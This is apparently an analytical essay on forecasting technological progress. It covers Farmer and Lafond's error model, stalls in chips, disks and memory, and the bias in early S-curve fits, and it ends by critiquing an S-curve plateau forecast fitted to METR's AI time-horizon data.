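They set θ at 0.63 for all technologies, so a shock that raises log cost by 0.20 this year adds another 0.126 next year. Some of this carryover may come from how prices are recorded, because changes in the yearly averages of a random walk are autocorrelated even if the walk's own changes aren't. Over long horizons, a θ of 0.63 multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9. In the DRAM example, the typical error rises from a factor of seven to a factor of about 13, although the formula is only approximate for so short a record.

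With autocorrelation added to the model, the errors matched the predicted curve fairly well. Overlapping forecasts make ordinary significance tests unreliable, so Farmer and Lafond used the model to simulate 10,000 artificial copies of their dataset. Between 16% and 21% of the copies, depending on the measure, deviated more from the curve than the real data did, so the real data are consistent with the model. The version without autocorrelation failed the same test badly.

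The agreement is weaker evidence for the model because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to reproduce the size of the errors. It is still some evidence, since a single adjustable number could easily have failed to match all twenty horizons at once. Estimating θ for each technology and averaging gives only about 0.25, a value that their test rejects. The gap may exist because short series give poor estimates of θ, as Farmer and Lafond point out, or because the trends themselves sometimes shifted and the higher θ accounts for the extra error. They could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

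Longer records gave better forecasts. As the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, errors fell about as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. This is a reason to be wary of discarding old data just because the recent trend looks different. At long horizons, though, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias isn't statistically significant at horizons up to eleven years, and few technologies have enough data to test it beyond that.

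### How the solar forecast turned out

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar panels, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63. They wrote that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

ITRPV (2026), an annual roadmap compiled by the solar industry, gives an average spot price for panels of $0.09 a watt at the end of 2025. US consumer prices had risen by nearly 40% since 2013, so the central forecast for 2025 was about $0.34 in 2025 dollars. Panels cost about a quarter of what the trend predicted, a log error of −1.33.

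The formula with autocorrelation gives a standard deviation of 0.82 for a twelve-year solar forecast. The actual price was 1.6 standard deviations below the forecast, and the model implied about a 5% chance of a price that low or lower. The price was still within the 95% range of about $0.07 to $1.70, but would have been outside the range calculated without autocorrelation.

The outcome fell within the forecast range, but the central forecast was poor. This only modestly supports the method, because an outcome can easily fall within a range whose top is 25 times its bottom.

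Most of the error is recent. The forecast for 2020 is $0.47 in 2021 dollars, and the actual price was $0.32, well within one standard deviation. The steep falls came in 2023 and 2024, and ITRPV attributes the 2024 fall to market conditions and overcapacity as well as better technology. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) report in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that Chinese companies often sold panels close to or below production cost. Some of the extra fall in price therefore came from manufacturers' losses rather than technological progress.

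Prices have since recovered a little. InfoLink (2026), a market research firm, recorded an average July price of $0.115 a watt for panels of the now dominant design sold outside China. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) found that Chinese export prices at the end of September were slightly below their early-July level. The trend forecast for 2026 is a little over $0.30 a watt in current dollars. InfoLink's average is somewhat more than a third of that, an error of about 1.2 standard deviations.

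Measured against US prices, the forecast was slightly too low. *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) reported in December that US prices had passed 40 cents per watt following new trade rules, which is above the central forecast. US prices were high before those rules. According to NLR, a US national laboratory, they were already 190% above the global spot price in the third quarter of 2024. Farmer and Lafond took their prices from firms that track the solar industry as a whole, so the global price is the fairer comparison. Still, switching from global to US prices turns an overestimate by a factor of nearly four into a small underestimate, even though solar power has an agreed unit.

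The same model can give the probability of passing a threshold by a certain date, which is closer to what a takeoff forecaster wants to know. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. The two price trends cross after eleven years, in 2024. If the rival's price stays constant, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after eleven and only 78% after twenty. Panels actually fell to about a third of their 2013 price by 2020, an outcome to which the model had given a probability of about 25%.

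### Why short AI records give wide ranges

Most measures of AI capability go back only a few years. Suppose a capability index has doubled every year for five years, and the exponential form is exactly right. Its yearly log improvement is 0.69, and if it is as volatile as similarly fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, K is about 0.55. The central forecast is a 32-fold rise over the next five years, with a typical error of a factor of 12, leaving out autocorrelation.

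Within one typical error either way, the forecast ranges from a rise of less than threefold to one of about 370-fold. The 95% range is far wider, from a decline of three-quarters to a 4,000-fold rise, because the forecaster can only roughly estimate the drift and the volatility from five observations. With a thirty-year record, the typical error over the same five years would be a factor of four.

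Measuring AI more often only partly solves this. Sixty monthly figures over five years give no better estimate of the drift than five yearly ones, because only the two end points determine it, but they do give a much better estimate of K. In this example they would cut the typical error from a factor of 12 to about 6, assuming the monthly shocks are independent. The remaining uncertainty goes away only as years pass.

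The value of K comes from cost data, and an AI index could be smoother. But with only a handful of observations, points close to a line are weak evidence of this, because the small deviations may be luck. Fitting a fixed line also assumes that deviations don't accumulate, so the error bars will usually be too narrow.

### Which surprises the range includes

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks, where a technology's rate of improvement changed. They didn't model the breaks separately, but their hindcasts included forecasts made before a break and checked after it, so those errors helped determine the width of the ranges. The breaks were evidently not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts. Large changes in drift over time could have made squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon, but the errors didn't grow that fast over twenty years. Farmer and Lafond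 also found little evidence that extreme yearly shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies.

The range therefore covers ordinary slowdowns and speed-ups like those in chemicals, chips and solar panels. It is less informative about promising technologies that never improve, because Farmer and Lafond left them out. It also can't cover a change in the process of improvement that has no counterpart in the sample. The hardware records may include a weak form of feedback, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but no product in the 53 cases took over the work of the people improving it.

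A sudden increase in research effort would be such a change, and the error formula for Wright's law gives some idea of how much it could matter. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows that the part of the squared error due to a misjudged slope, τ²/m, has to be multiplied by

(future growth of experience)² / [(past growth of experience)² + (its standard deviation)²]

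Experience here means cumulative production, and its growth is the average yearly change in its logarithm. Erratic past growth makes the slope easier to estimate, which is why the standard deviation is in the denominator. When experience keeps growing at the same steady rate, the multiplier is 1 and the formula is the same as for Moore's law.

Suppose cumulative research effort has grown steadily and then starts growing five times as fast, as it might if AI systems joined the workforce. The multiplier is then 25. With ten years of data, error in the estimated slope becomes the larger source of forecast error after about five months instead of ten years, and the typical log error of a ten-year forecast is 3.6 times as large. This holds even if Wright's law stays true and the forecaster knows the exact amount of future effort.

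## When and why did exponential improvement stall?

Processor clock speeds, hard disks and computer memory all improved exponentially for decades, then slowed sharply between about 2004 and 2010. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges allow for such breaks but don't explain them. Engineers had usually identified the obstacle years earlier, but they were much worse at predicting when it would slow progress, and several of the limits they announced turned out not to exist.

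A stall is a lasting fall in a technology's rate of improvement to well below its earlier trend. These are the clearest cases.

| Measure | Before | After | Change came around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | +30% a year | roughly flat | 2004 |
| Processor speed on a single task | +50% a year | +21% a year | 2004 |
| Hard-disk price per gigabyte | −30% to −40% a year | −16% a year | 2010 |
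| Memory (DRAM) price per gigabyte | −37% a year | −15% a year | 2010 |
| Airspeed record | +4% a year | no change | 1976 |

Coal and nuclear power are also famous disappointments, but neither had a long record of falling costs to begin with.

### Clock speed and heat

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. In *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found that clock speed rose 200-fold between Intel's 386, launched in 1985, and the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, and then stagnated.

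For much of that time, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. This is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power that a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, works through one generation of chips, in which every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its old size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, while frequency rises by a factor of 1.43. Power therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half. The circuit also takes up half the area, so each square millimetre of the chip produces as much heat as before.

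If the voltage stays the same, the smaller circuit uses as much power as the old one but takes up half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. After three generations, it is eight times as high.

By the mid-2000s, voltage had almost stopped falling. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, gives two limits. Voltage was difficult to reduce below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. A new insulator eased the leakage through that layer in 2007, but voltage remained hard to reduce because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. Borkar expected this off-state leakage to grow fivefold with each generation.

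Clock speeds had also been rising faster than transistor improvements alone could explain, because designers kept dividing the work into shorter steps so that less had to happen in each clock tick. Without this, according to Danowitz and colleagues, processors would have been running at only about 500 megahertz by the early 2010s. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributes half of the increase in frequency to these shorter steps and explains that they couldn't keep getting shorter because a working clock tick must last at least about six to eight basic switching delays. Transistor improvements could continue to raise clock speeds for a while, but the gains from shorter steps were about to run out.

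Processor performance slowed along with clock speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that the speed at which processors ran a single stream of instructions grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004. According to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), this speed rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004 but 4.6-fold over the next eight years. The 4.6-fold figure comes from a trend line estimated by eye. In a talk at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Keast (2006) described the stall in processor speed as the first in 35 years.

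Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, had seen the obstacle five years ahead. If Intel's trends had continued to 2010, a chip would have used 2,000 watts, compared with 100 in 1999, or about 10,000 watts if voltage had stopped falling. Nobody could cool such a chip in an ordinary computer, so at least one of the trends had to end, but the calculation didn't show which one. Borkar recommended smaller chips and further cuts in voltage, which would have let clock speeds keep rising.

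The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap was far more optimistic. Kahng chaired the working group on chip design for its 2001 edition, which dropped the assumption that clock speed would double with each generation. That edition still listed clock speeds of 6.7 gigahertz for 2007, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. Typical desktop processors in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz, so the 2016 figure was about seven times too high. The roadmap also projected that supply voltage would fall to 0.4 volts by 2016.

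These numbers were partly targets, meant to show suppliers what the industry would need, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. It isn't clear how many contributors believed them. The roadmap added a limit on chip power to its clock-speed forecast and cut expected growth to about 8% a year only in 2007, when the stall was already obvious.

### Hard disks

The density of data on disks grew even faster than the density of transistors on chips. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) shows it growing 25% a year at first, then 60%, then 100%. If a drive costs the same to make, 60% growth in density cuts the price of a gigabyte by 37%, and a doubling halves it. Prices fell at about those rates.

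Disk prices began to fall more slowly in 2010. David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital archives, recalls in *Patting myself on back* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) that in early 2011 people still widely regarded drops of 30–40% a year as a law of nature. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, and the resulting price spike made the change of trend hard to see. The old rate didn't return when the factories reopened, although many people had expected it to. By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied, and from 2013 to 2017 the price fell by only about half.

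A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Smaller bits need smaller grains, but ordinary warmth can flip the magnetisation of grains that are too small and corrupt the data. Scientific American describes this as the superparamagnetic effect. Physicists understood the effect well before it held back disk development, but their first estimate of the limit was too low. Weller and Doerner cite a prediction by Charap and colleagues that the effect would become a problem at about 40 gigabits per square inch. By around 2001, as White reported, laboratories had passed 50 gigabits per square inch, and one terabit (1,000 gigabits) looked achievable.

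*The Feasibility of Magnetic Recording at 1 Terabit per Square Inch* (2000) examined how far conventional recording could go, with thermal stability as the main obstacle. The density in its title was close to the level where progress later stalled. According to Tom's Hardware, density had been stuck at around 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years by 2021. But the physics indicated only the density at which progress would stall, and a forecaster also needed to know when that would happen.

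By then, predictions of a ceiling had lost credibility. Engineers had earlier put the maximum density at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and the industry easily passed all three. Grochowski and Halem noted that past limits "have all been proven wrong", but they expected growth of 100% a year to slow.

The industry also thought it had a successor ready in heat-assisted recording, which briefly warms the disk so that it can write to more stable grains. DSHR's Blog (2016) reproduces a 2008 roadmap in which the manufacturer Seagate expected this technology in 2009. In *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), Rosenthal notes that deployment was only just starting at the beginning of 2025, 23 years after Seagate had demonstrated the technology. Density was then rising about 8% a year.

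Improvement stalled partly because the next step was becoming more expensive while the sales that would have paid for it were declining. The market researcher TrendFocus points to a shrinking market for disks in personal computers and consumer devices, which led manufacturers to cut their development budgets.

The trend in disks is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, who extrapolated it just before it stalled. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) reports on a study in which Kryder and Chang Soo Kim calculated that, if progress continued at the same pace, a small drive in 2020 would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40, or less than $3 a terabyte. In 2017, a large buyer was still paying around $25 a terabyte.

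Kryder and Kim did expect a stall, but in flash memory, which they thought would reach its technical limits before 2020. Flash makers avoided those limits by stacking memory cells in layers, and flash density is still growing quickly. Kryder and Kim were right, however, that disks would remain cheaper than flash.

Rosenthal's forecast was better. DSHR's Blog (2013) dates his prediction of a significant slowdown to just before the floods. In 2014, he and Preeti Gupta plotted future price falls of 10% and 20% a year, and the actual rate over the next three years was between the two. The higher figure came from the industry's roadmap, which by then was much less ambitious. It helped that Rosenthal followed the disk industry closely, though the change was also starting to appear in the price data.

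### Memory, supercomputers and aircraft

*Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (AI Impacts) finds that the price fell tenfold every five years on average from 1957 to 2020. From 2010, however, it fell at a rate that would take about 14 years to produce a tenfold drop. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and these capacitors have become hard to shrink without losing the charge. The number of large manufacturers also dropped to three in the early 2010s, which probably weakened competition. Price data alone can't show how much each factor contributed to the slowdown.

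Supercomputer improvement slowed for a related reason. Once individual processors were no longer getting much faster, owners had to buy more of them and pay for the electricity. The speed of the slowest machine on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers grew by about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, then by about 55% a year over the next few years. That is still extremely fast, so growth stalled only relative to the earlier trend.

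Aircraft stopped getting faster mainly because nobody would pay for the next generation of engine. Jet engines raised the official airspeed record from about 975 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,530 in 1976, where it remains. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the record's rise to three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limit and a better one took over. The last one reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop a successor.

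According to Astral Codex Ten, a smart engineer could have calculated that limit and a smart economist could have foreseen that no country would fund the next engine. That may be true, but this judgement came long afterwards, and the post names nobody who made both predictions at the time.

### Nuclear power and coal

The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants doubled or tripled over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot. Farmer and Lafond mention the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer as one influence on nuclear and coal prices, but they don't estimate how much of the increase it explains. Construction delays and design changes also raised costs, and regulation's share of the increase is still disputed.

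Farmer and Lafond cite work by Cooper showing that for several decades American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Experts kept predicting improvement that never arrived, whereas the roadmaps for chips failed because a long trend suddenly ended.

The inflation-adjusted price of coal has no long-run trend. Over 150 years it has fluctuated by a factor of about three, and when Farmer and Lafond wrote, it was about the same as in 1890. Mining equipment improved enormously over that time. A likely explanation is that miners used up the most accessible seams first, so the poorer deposits that remained offset the gains from better machines.

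### When a component stalls but the product improves

The clock-speed stall looks much less serious to someone buying computing power. Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, and chip makers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. The National Research Council concluded that sequential computing had to give way to parallelism. Danowitz and colleagues found that the basic switching speed of transistors was also still improving, even though the frequency at which designers could practically run them had stalled.

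The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) asked whether the computer revolution had stalled after 2004, when American productivity growth slowed. They presented evidence that semiconductor technology was still advancing rapidly.

Parallel chips can't replace a faster clock in every task. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the program run more than ten times as fast. Training a neural network suits parallel chips unusually well because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The modern growth of AI happened entirely after clock speeds had stalled.

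Ordinary processors have continued to improve too, though more slowly. *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), also from The Shape of Code, plots 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024 and fits a straight line to them. Scores rise by about the same amount each year, so the percentage increase gradually shrinks. The gains may come partly from larger caches and faster memory access.

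Disks show the same gap between component and product. The largest drives doubled in capacity, from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while density barely grew, because manufacturers fitted more platters into each drive. The price of coal has no downward trend, but the cost of building a coal-fired power station has dropped considerably since the early twentieth century. Even the airspeed record depends on a definition that excludes rocket planes, one of which flew at more than twice the record speed in 1967.

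A product can also stay expensive after one of its components becomes cheap. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar installation haven't fallen as fast as the cost of the panels. As the cost of the panels approaches zero, those other costs make up nearly all of the total.

So anyone who counts stalls needs to choose the level of description in advance. For a takeoff forecast, the relevant level is what AI systems can do, especially in AI research. A stall in one ingredient, such as the supply of human-written text, matters only if developers can't find a substitute. Substitutes aren't always available. Chip makers could turn spare transistors into extra processors, but nuclear engineers had nothing comparable to offset rising construction costs.

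### How common are stalls?

No one has a complete list of technologies with the dates on which they stalled. The nearest thing is the list of 13 out of 66 technologies (20%) that Farmer and Lafond dropped because they weren't clearly improving. They dropped six of the ten energy technologies, but none of the four kinds of computer and electronic hardware.

| Sector | Technologies dropped |
|---|---|
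| Energy | Nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power, onshore gas pipelines |
| Chemicals | Carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, magnesium |
| Food | Corn, refined cane sugar |
| Consumer goods | Free-standing gas ranges |

The test measures whether a technology improved over its whole record, not whether it slowed down, so the 20% failure rate is not a stall rate. Only nuclear electricity and crude oil became more expensive on average. Brazilian ethanol failed even though it got about 5% cheaper a year, faster than many of the technologies that passed, because its price fluctuated so much that the average decline could have been luck. A technology that improved quickly for twenty years and then stopped for five could easily pass.

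Leaving out the 13 makes the remaining record look more reliable than it would have looked to a forecaster in 1960, who could not have known that nuclear power would be one of them.

The fastest-improving technologies are the most relevant to AI, but their record is worse. Two of the five fastest improvers in the database, hard disks and DRAM, have since stalled. According to The Shape of Code, growth in transistors per chip has also slowed a lot. Most of the database comes from the collection that Nagy and colleagues had used by 2013, so it can contain at most a few years of the two stalls that began around 2010, and the hindcasts were barely tested on them.

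After ten years at the slower rate, the price of DRAM was about 17 times what the old trend predicted. Under the error formula, that is an error of about 1.6 standard deviations for a forecast based on the full DRAM record, with autocorrelation included, which is within the 95% range. Disk prices were more than seven times the trend after only four years, an error of about 2.1 standard deviations and right at the edge of the range. As with solar panels, only very wide ranges covered the outcome, and the central forecast would still have projected a return to the old rate.

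Memory prices followed their fast trend for about 53 years, processor speeds for 35 and disk prices for 30. Three stalls in 118 years of rapid progress imply, very roughly, a 2.5% chance of a stall each year and 23% each decade. These technologies were included because they stalled, so the true rate should be lower. Adding the fifty-year record of solar panels, which slowed in the late 1990s but recovered, brings the chance per decade down to about 17%. But the three stalls all occurred in the same industry within a few years, so they amount to fewer than three independent events. The estimate also ignores how long a trend has already lasted, which the Lindy rule takes into account.

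### Physical and economic limits on AI

Most of the causes of these stalls have some counterpart in AI, and the closest is power. Individual processors no longer speed up much, so AI developers get more computation largely by running more chips at once, and the heat problem that used to affect a single chip now affects a whole data centre. Deloitte, in *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, uses an estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, about 60% of it for servers.

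If the largest facility uses one gigawatt today and its power use triples every year, in three years it would need 27 gigawatts, roughly the output of 27 large nuclear reactors. At the same cost per gigawatt, it would cost about $1 trillion. More efficient chips would provide more computation per gigawatt, but they wouldn't make this rate of construction affordable for long. Like the shortening of processor steps in the 1990s, growth in spending can steepen a trend for years but not indefinitely, because it has to slow once the money required becomes large compared with the economy.

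Supplies of some components are already tight. In August, TechSpot (2026) cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, mainly because of demand from AI, and were back at 2007 levels. AI has thus helped reverse nearly two decades of price declines in one of its own inputs. The underlying technology hasn't gone backwards, and new factories should eventually relieve the shortage. Prices can also turn quickly. Earlier in the year, TechSpot reported that prices for the newer DDR5 memory had fallen nearly 30% in a month, although those for older DDR4 chips had risen 2,200% in twelve months.

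Hard disks are scarce for the same reason. In 2025, DSHR's Blog cited waits of more than 52 weeks for the large drives that data centres use. Manufacturers had reportedly added little capacity in the decade after the disk stall, and an industry that cuts investment when its market shrinks can't expand quickly when a new customer appears.

The most accessible training data may be used up first, as happened with coal. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers have so far avoided each expected shortage by finding new ways to generate data, and that nobody knows how long this will continue. Warnings about data therefore have a mixed record, like the early warnings about disk density, but that doesn't show that there is no limit.

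Airspeed stopped improving for lack of demand, but the shortages of memory and disks suggest that demand for AI currently exceeds supply. AI development budgets could still shrink if investors came to expect poor returns, as they did for disks, even if much technical progress remained possible. Regulation could also slow AI, as it may have slowed nuclear power. The AI Futures Project sets this possibility aside in its forecast.

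## Can a levelling-off be predicted before it happens?

Growth data alone rarely show where growth will level off. The ceiling of an S-curve has almost no effect on its early course, so forecasters who fit the curve before growth slows get estimates of the ceiling that are very uncertain and usually too low. They do better when they can take the curve's shape from older technologies or measure whatever limits growth. Both are easier when forecasting the spread of a product than when forecasting the capability of AI.

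### Two ceilings that fit the same data

A logistic curve grows at the rate g(1 − x/K), so when x is 2% of the ceiling K, growth is only 2% slower than it would be with no ceiling. A forecaster has to detect that small difference in noisy data while estimating g from the same data.

Suppose a capability index rises from 1 to 8 in six years. Two logistic curves pass through both points, one with a ceiling of 100 (g = 0.359) and the other with a ceiling of 1,000 (g = 0.348).

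| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 43 | 61 |
| 18 | 87 | 344 |
| 24 | 98 | 808 |

The curves are never more than 1.6% apart over the six years of data, because a slightly higher g makes up for the lower ceiling. Even in year 12, when the first curve is almost halfway to its ceiling, they differ by a factor of only 1.4. One reason METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives against fitting a logistic curve to AI time horizons is that small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings.

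*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The inflection point is where growth in absolute terms stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve this is halfway to the ceiling, so half the growth has already happened by the time the data extend past it.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves and tried to recover their ceilings from the early part of each. With data up to 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the correct value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Taking more observations of the same early stretch made the estimates less scattered but did not remove the bias.

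Those results come from a fitting method that matched the noise in the simulation. When Wagenvoort instead fitted the curve to the raw levels, as many analysts do, the middle half of the ceiling estimates ranged from a fifth of the true value to twenty times it, and the median was still too low. So an S-curve fitted early will usually predict a levelling-off too soon, even when growth is logistic.

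S-curves have shown little advantage on real data either. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of research papers in over 170 technical fields. S-curves did about as well as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values. For a minority of emerging fields, the S-curves' percentage errors were about a hundred times larger. Paper counts are a rough measure of progress, but a forecast would be most useful in emerging fields.

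Forecasters can predict a levelling-off before it starts if they can measure the limit on growth directly. In an epidemic, that limit is the number of people who can still catch the disease, which health officials can estimate while cases are still doubling. Nobody knows what the equivalent number would be for AI capability.

### Solar power and other premature ceilings

The best-known forecasts of a levelling-off concern solar power. In successive editions of its annual energy outlook, the International Energy Agency expected the amount of new solar capacity added each year to level off, but it kept growing. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra that compares these forecasts with what happened. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly forecasting that the decline was about to slow.

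Wagenvoort suggests that the bias in S-curve fitting helps explain why forecasters underestimated renewable energy. The bias can explain this only to the extent that they relied on fitted S-curves, and official scenarios also depend on assumptions about policy.

Astral Codex Ten chose these cases to illustrate ceilings that people announced too early. Kryder's forecast for hard disks and the 2001 roadmap for chips were wrong in the opposite direction, because they extended trends that were about to stall. The examples show that experts can be wrong for years about when a trend will level off, but they don't show which mistake is more common.

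### Borrowing the shape from mature technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues found a way to avoid part of the problem. They collected 1,362 records of how technologies spread and kept 120 for technologies that had nearly finished spreading. If those technologies all followed a curve of the same shape, a forecaster could assume that shape and estimate fewer numbers from the early data.

The shape they settled on is the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a relative of the logistic in which the growth rate is

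g(1 − (x/K)^β)

With β = 1, this is the logistic curve. Wagenvoort and colleagues set β to 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth slow down earlier. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen by 14%, compared with 5% on a logistic curve, so early data contain more information about the ceiling if the shape is right. They also started each forecast from the range of growth rates and noise levels seen across the whole collection, so that forecasts for technologies with short records didn't rely on those records alone.

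They then ran hindcasts from the dates when each technology reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its final level. From the 5% mark, where 68 technologies had enough early data, the median forecast was within a factor of two of what happened, even decades later, though many individual forecasts were worse. The logistic curve did somewhat worse at every horizon. Forecasts with the Gompertz curve, on which percentage growth slows from the beginning, were accurate at short range but much too low and far too confident at longer range.

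The Gompertz result is a reason for caution about the word "universal", which Wagenvoort and colleagues use for the common shape. Earlier in the project, with 47 technologies, Farmer presented the Gompertz curve as the universal one. A larger collection and tests on later data changed that conclusion. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that their spread isn't logistic once the data include how intensively people use a technology, not just whether they have it.

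The hindcasts were also easier than real forecasting in several ways:

- Wagenvoort and colleagues chose β from complete histories, including the years that they then forecast.
- They had to widen the forecast ranges afterwards because the original ones were somewhat overconfident.
- They knew when each technology was at 5% of its final level only because it had since finished growing. A forecaster at the time could not have known this.
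- Every technology in the collection had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling, which excludes those that failed early and those still growing fast.

The method's forecasts are much less precise when growth has not yet begun to slow, as wind and solar power show. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and the 90% range for its output in 2050 is 4–17 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of about four. Solar power is still growing almost exponentially, and the same range for solar power is 18–290 petawatt-hours, a factor of sixteen. In an earlier version of the forecast, in Wagenvoort's thesis, the estimate of how far solar power had already grown ranged from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level.

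These curves measure adoption, so the factor of two is no guide to forecasts of AI capability, though it may help forecast how many people will use AI.

Tankwa treats S-curves as regularities in past data, not as laws or causes, and groups their common misuses under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Applying an adoption curve to AI capability would involve the two most relevant here, stage and object. A stage error is fitting a confident curve to a technology still in its formative years. An object error is treating different quantities, such as total stock, yearly additions and market share, as if they followed the same curve.

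*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that, in hindcasts for solar and wind power, measures of a technology's current growth phase predicted better than fitted S-curves did. Peak growth in the countries that adopted the technology first also gave a reliable upper limit for growth worldwide. AI capability has no equivalent of these early adopters, because nobody has already been through the stage that a takeoff forecast covers.

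### A plateau forecast for AI

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani concluded in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress might already have passed the inflection point of an S-curve. They fitted the curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had earlier fitted an exponential to data of this kind, with time horizons doubling about every seven months, and had reported that an S-curve would bend only far in the future.

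They didn't highlight the ceiling, but the inflection date implies one. METR's figures were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The fitted curve should therefore have been at about 1 hour 45 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling would be about three and a half hours.

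Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were levelling off, so the two curves together looked like one long exponential.

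They compared five curves by their mean squared error on the data used to fit them. The longest horizon in the data was under three hours, so the units must be minutes squared, and the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
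| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The measure of error favours the single S-curve, which seems to win easily. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. A curve that gave it three minutes would be 90 times too high, yet its squared error would be only about 9. A curve that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes by 20% would have a squared error of about 1,050. In practice, the curve has to fit the eight models released from September 2024 onwards. Their horizons rose roughly in a straight line, like the middle of an S-curve.

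METR fitted its exponential by minimising the error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a 20% miss counts the same for every model, so the curve wasn't designed to do well on this test. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to minimise squared error in minutes, and it has three adjustable parameters, compared with two for METR's exponential.

The product of two exponentials, in the last row of the table, has an error more than eight times as large as that of METR's exponential. It should be able to fit at least as well, because it turns into METR's exponential when the boost from reasoning is set close to zero. Its error is larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the product curves to the models' success on individual tasks rather than to the horizons, so the ranking partly reflects how they fitted each curve.

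Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, and note that they tested all the curves in-sample and that their own curves have more parameters. They also say that nobody has validated the assumption that the two components multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. They make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons".

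### What happened next

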